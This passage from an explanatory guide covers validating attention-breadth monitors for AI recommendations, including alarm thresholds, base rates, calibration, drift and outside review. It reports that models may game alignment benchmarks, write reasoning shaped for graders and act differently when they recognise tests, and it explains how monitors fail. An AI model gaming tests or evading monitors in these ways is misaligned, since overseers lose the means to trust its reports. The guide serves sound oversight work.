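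Even a perfect AUC for predicting errors wouldn't show that attention entropy measures breadth. Response length predicts hallucinations well for the X-rays, but it doesn't measure how much of the image the model used. An accurate breadth measure could also have an AUC of 0.5, because the model can get both narrow and broad tasks wrong. A question about one valve may need a single section, while a summary may need all forty. If a company wants only an error detector, it can use any number that predicts errors on new cases. But if it tells a plant manager that a recommendation drew on "effectively 3 of 40 sections", it needs planted evidence and deletion tests to support that claim.

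### Comparing models by their entropy

In the study by Hu and colleagues, rising entropy went with failure. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, August 2026) found what looks like the opposite. The team trained 26 models of seven to eight billion parameters on the same data, varying a few design choices, and then trained each model further on texts of 64K tokens. Scores on a benchmark with texts of 32K tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and models with higher attention entropy and stronger attention sinks tended to do better. Sink strength explained 38% of the variation in scores, a figure that does not apply to entropy.

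High entropy and strong sinks are a strange combination, because a sink on a single token lowers entropy. The researchers counted the first 100 tokens as the sink, so some of the attention to the sink may be spread over many tokens.

QK norm, a design choice that rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the head compares them, probably explains much of the pattern. Among these models, those with QK norm had lower entropy, weaker sinks and worse long-context scores, so entropy may track performance only because QK norm affects both. The direction of its effect on entropy is unclear, since Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work by Yang and colleagues in which models with QK norm had higher entropy. The number of harmful design choices a model had, out of four, explained 67% of the variation in scores without any data on its attention.

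The two studies are compatible because Hu and colleagues followed individual models as the text grew beyond their training length, while Bertsch and colleagues compared different models on the same documents. A rise in entropy can be a bad sign within one model even if better models start with higher entropy. You would have to compare models that all use QK norm, or all lack it, to find out whether entropy predicts long-context ability beyond the effect of QK norm.

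## Setting alarm thresholds and keeping the measure valid in use

After a measure has passed these tests, an overseer still has to decide which values should trigger action. The right threshold depends on the action, how often the model goes wrong, and how bad each kind of mistake is. It also depends on whether the measure still behaves as it did during testing, which can change without anyone noticing.

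### Which reading is the warning sign

For the plant restart, low breadth is the warning sign. Low breadth is normal for a question about one valve, where high breadth may mean that the model found no passage with the answer. A company that has just updated its model may care only about whether breadth has changed on unchanged files.

It's risky to choose the direction of an alarm threshold by reasoning alone. In one of the hallucination studies, a high peak in attention entropy raised the predicted chance of an error, while a high average lowered it. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for monitors that look for misuse. Harmless prompts can produce broad attention and malicious ones narrow attention, so they don't consider the level of entropy a reliable sign of risk. Instead, they measure how far entropy moves from its level on the last tokens of the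 prompt as the model writes.

An alarm can also go off at both unusually low and unusually high values. But if the company accepts false alarms on 5% of sound recommendations, it has to split that 5% between the two ends, so each threshold will catch fewer bad cases than it would with the full 5%.

### Base rates and costs

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 1% of them are bad because the system overlooked something in the file. Suppose also that a breadth alarm goes off for 80% of the bad recommendations and 5% of the sound ones. The alarm catches 80 of the 100 bad recommendations, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, flag a bad recommendation.

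The same alarm looks much better where bad cases are common:

| Share of recommendations that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets where about half the cases are bad, so readers need to recalculate a figure like "94% of alarms were correct" for their own base rate. To make half the alarms real at a base rate of 1%, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% without losing any detections.

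An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. Suppose an engineer can check a recommendation for $100 and always spots a bad one, and each bad one that goes undetected costs $20,000. Checking all 10,000 recommendations costs $1 million. Checking only the flagged ones costs $57,500, and the 20 bad ones that the alarm misses cost another $400,000. The total of $457,500 is less than half the cost of checking everything, even though 86% of the checks on flagged recommendations find nothing.

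If a miss costs more than about $47,000, however, checking everything is cheaper, because the 20 missed cases cost more than the alarm saves. A mistake in restarting a plant could easily cost more than that, so a breadth alarm should add to the full review there, not replace it. The engineer might use the alarm to choose which files to read twice.

### Checking at every token

The 5% in this example applies to a whole recommendation. If the monitor checks breadth after every generated token, each check is another chance of a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of *a* per check and *n* independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

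1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token gives a 39% chance of a false alarm over a 500-token answer. If 1% of answers are bad and the alarm catches 80% of them, only about 2% of the flagged answers would be bad. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per answer would require a rate of about 0.01% per token. Monitoring 32 layers separately would multiply the number of checks by 32.

In practice, checks are correlated, because breadth at one token tends to resemble breadth at the next. In the tests by Dang and colleagues, an alarm based on attention entropy was active on 0.57% of the steps in harmless responses. Independent checks at that rate would flag about 17% of responses over 32 steps, but the alarm flagged only 5.09%, because false alarms tended to cluster in the same few responses. The formula therefore overestimates the share of harmless responses flagged, and the actual rate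 has to be measured.

### Setting the threshold on harmless runs

*TERM* compares monitoring signals using a good protocol for this, whatever the merits of the signals themselves. Dang and colleagues recorded 1,200 responses from each of three language models without interfering with the output. For each model, 550 prompts were harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, and the other 650 came from collections of misuse prompts.

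They set the threshold using the signal's highest value in each harmless response. If the threshold is above 95% of these maxima, 5% of the harmless responses trigger an alarm, regardless of how many checks each response had or how correlated the checks were. An alarm on low breadth would use the lowest value in each response instead. The harmless responses must be as long as those in actual use, because a longer response has more chances to reach an extreme value. The recordings stopped after at most 32 tokens, so their thresholds would probably be too low for a 500-token answer.

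They also divided the prompts into five groups, or folds. They set the threshold using four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold had been the test fold. Prompts that were identical or contained the same underlying request always went into the same fold. Otherwise the test fold could include near-copies of prompts used to set the threshold, and the results would look too good. For incident files, all the questions about one file and any earlier drafts of that file should go into the same fold.

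The training folds also determined whether a rise or a fall in several signals, including attention entropy, counted as a warning. One signal, fixed in advance to raise the alarm when attention spread out, detected almost none of the misuse prompts. A version whose direction came from the training folds detected 77% of them within 32 steps. The prompts' labels only record which collection they came from, so the 77% doesn't show how often the alarm would precede a harmful answer.

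If you choose the direction on the same cases that you use for the final test, a useless signal can look useful. With 50 bad and 50 sound cases, the AUC of a signal that contains no information typically misses 0.5 by about 0.06 in one direction or the other. Someone who tries 32 layers, picks the best one and flips the direction when that helps could reach about 0.64 by luck, if the layers were independent. (Layers in one model are correlated, so the real figure would be lower.)

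On the held-out folds, the false alarm rate for attention entropy was 5.09%, against a target of 5%. But all the harmless prompts came from the same two collections, so this shows only that the threshold works for more prompts of the same kind. In another analysis, Dang and colleagues changed the harmless prompts and kept the misuse prompts the same. Attention entropy separated the misuse prompts from school maths problems almost perfectly in many layers. It separated them from ordinary harmless instructions little better than chance in many layers, and worse in some. Maths problems differ from misuse prompts in much more than intent, so the entropy may largely have reflected the difference between a sum and a request. A company should therefore calibrate the alarm on its own routine files and questions, including the difficult ones.

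The size of the harmless set limits how strict a threshold can be. With 550 harmless responses, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. If *n* independent harmless responses produce no alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. You would therefore need about 3,000 harmless responses with no false alarms to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

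### When a threshold expires

An alarm threshold is set from the distribution of harmless values, so it becomes unreliable when that distribution shifts. Gated attention, a new tokenizer or training on longer texts can each shift it. So can a new kind of task, because it changes how much of the file is needed for a good answer.

Even a moderate shift matters. Suppose that the logarithm of breadth follows a bell curve for sound recommendations and another of the same width for bad ones, and that an alarm for low breadth starts with the 80% detection and 5% false alarms from above. After a model update, all the values move by one standard deviation:

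| Change after the update | False alarms | Bad cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% |
| All values fall | 26% | 97% |
| All values rise | 0.4% | 44% |

People will complain about the first kind of shift within days. The second is more dangerous because the alarm goes off less often, which looks like an improvement, even though it misses more than half the bad cases.

The alarm may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Those classifiers are a different kind of monitor, but a breadth alarm could fail in the same way. With a 5% false alarm rate and 200 recommendations a day, there should be about ten false alarms a day, and the chance of having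 none is less than 1 in 25,000. If a day passes without an alarm, someone should check that the monitor is on.

A sensible retest schedule could look like this:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every day | Run one test file that should trigger the alarm and one that shouldn't, and look into any day without alarms |
| Every month | Compare recent breadth figures with those from calibration, and have an engineer check a random sample of unflagged recommendations |
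| After any change to the model, including further training | Repeat the planted-evidence and deletion tests, then set a new threshold on fresh harmless runs |
| After a change of tokenizer | Also check that tokens still map correctly to words or sections |
| After a change in the attention design | Also reconsider the quantity and the exclusions, such as attention sinks |
| When new kinds of file or question appear | Collect new sound and bad cases, and check the direction of the signal again |
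| Every six months, even if nothing seems to have changed | Repeat everything with test files that nobody has used before |

To make a file that should trigger the alarm, you can give the model only three of the 40 sections and still count the other 37 as part of the file. The monthly sample catches only serious failures. If 0.2% of the unflagged recommendations are bad, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about four times out of five.

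The tests can also become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top to be distinguished. If the AI system always finds all eight planted pump records, the next round should require sixteen, spread over a longer file.

### When the measure also shapes training

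Suppose the company rewards the model during training for scoring high on the breadth measure. The score then goes up, but the rise is no longer independent evidence that the model uses more of the file, because training favors any change that raises the score. Such a change can alter the model's attention patterns without affecting what drives its output.

The reward needn't be explicit. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* weighted tokens by attention entropy during training, although the paper treats entropy as a diagnostic, not a reward. Selecting models by their score has a similar effect. If a team trains 20 versions of a model that attend equally widely, measures each with a random error of about one section, and keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be about 1.9 sections too high on average. Measuring the chosen version again on new files removes this error, but it doesn't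 undo the effect of a reward, because a reward changes the model.

Measuring how much the recommendation changes when a section is removed is better, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If the company rewards large changes, the model could earn the reward by letting irrelevant sections, such as the cafeteria menu, sway its recommendation.

The same difficulty affects tests of a model's values. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it's hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one topic in Anthropic's August 2026 report is that training exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure. A monitor that reads this reasoning may therefore be reading text the model learned to write for a grader.

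A measuring tool can also lack independence if it is derived from the model it measures. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe what another model's internal vectors represent. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss that of the model it was trained from. The same pattern appeared in 20 further models with secret words. An embedding model used to decide which passages are similar should therefore not be derived from the model under test.

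The remedy is to reserve at least one test that never influences training or the choice of a model version. For example, a separate team could keep a set of planted files and a deletion test to itself, and record each time anyone uses them. If attention breadth rises after training but the deletion test shows no change, the company should rely on the deletion test.

### What an outside reviewer should ask

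An outside reviewer should first ask whether the method would have given a different result if there had been a problem. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

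The review's objection applies to any monitor that reports good news, though the review isn't about breadth measures. In the invented example, a recommendation that triggers no alarm has a 0.21% chance of being bad, down from 1%. If the alarm detected only 10% of bad cases, the chance would fall only to 0.95%, so a year without alarms would be almost no evidence that the recommendations were good. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of known bad cases the alarm detects, and how many such cases were tested.

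Reviewers also have good reason to ask to see the failures themselves. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A reviewer of a breadth monitor could ask for every bad recommendation that the alarm missed, with the file and the breadth figure, and state publicly what the company held back.

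Values close to a threshold should be reported with an interval. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an alarm goes off below four effective sections and the measured value is 4.1, with an interval from 3.5 to 4.8, it is misleading to report only that the value is above the threshold. The company should decide beforehand what to do when the interval includes the threshold.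 For a plant restart, it makes sense to treat this case as an alarm.

A reviewer should also compare the validation tests with real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's best-known measure, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, relies mostly on tasks that are tidier than real software work, and that the results on the messier half should have been the headline. METR had published those results, so the dispute is about emphasis. Planted pump records are also very tidy, since each one is a clear sentence in a single section. Real files contain scanned tables, abbreviations and engineers who contradict each other. A breadth measure that works on the planted records may do worse on real files, so a reviewer should ask for separate results on each.

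Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If planted files look artificial, the model might read them more thoroughly than ordinary ones, so it helps to mix them into normal work and copy the style of real files.

### A reporting checklist

A report that gives a breadth figure should cover every item below. The right-hand column describes an invented report on one incident file. If the figure also triggers an alarm, the report should add the threshold, the expected share of bad cases, and the date and model version of the last calibration.

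| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Fall in the log-probability of the recommendation when irrelevant text of the same length replaces a section. Only falls count; the report lists increases separately |
| Exclusions | The system's standing instructions and the start marker, because neither belongs to the file |
| Categories | The file's 40 numbered sections, none of them exact copies |
| Index and order | Hill numbers: 3.1 at order 1 and 2.6 at order 2 |
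| Averaging | None, because each effect applies to the whole recommendation |
| Length handling | The count appears next to the total, "3.1 of 40". Calibration used files of 30 to 50 sections |
| Estimator and interval | Plug-in estimate, since the test covered every section. Ten sets of replacement text gave values from 2.7 to 3.6 at order 1 |
| Validation results | Breadth rose from 1.3 to 7.1 when a question needed eight planted records instead of one. On held-out files, the alarm caught 80% of bad cases and flagged 5% of sound ones |
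| Known failures | Misses facts that appear in two sections or that the model knows from training. Nobody has tested it on scanned tables |
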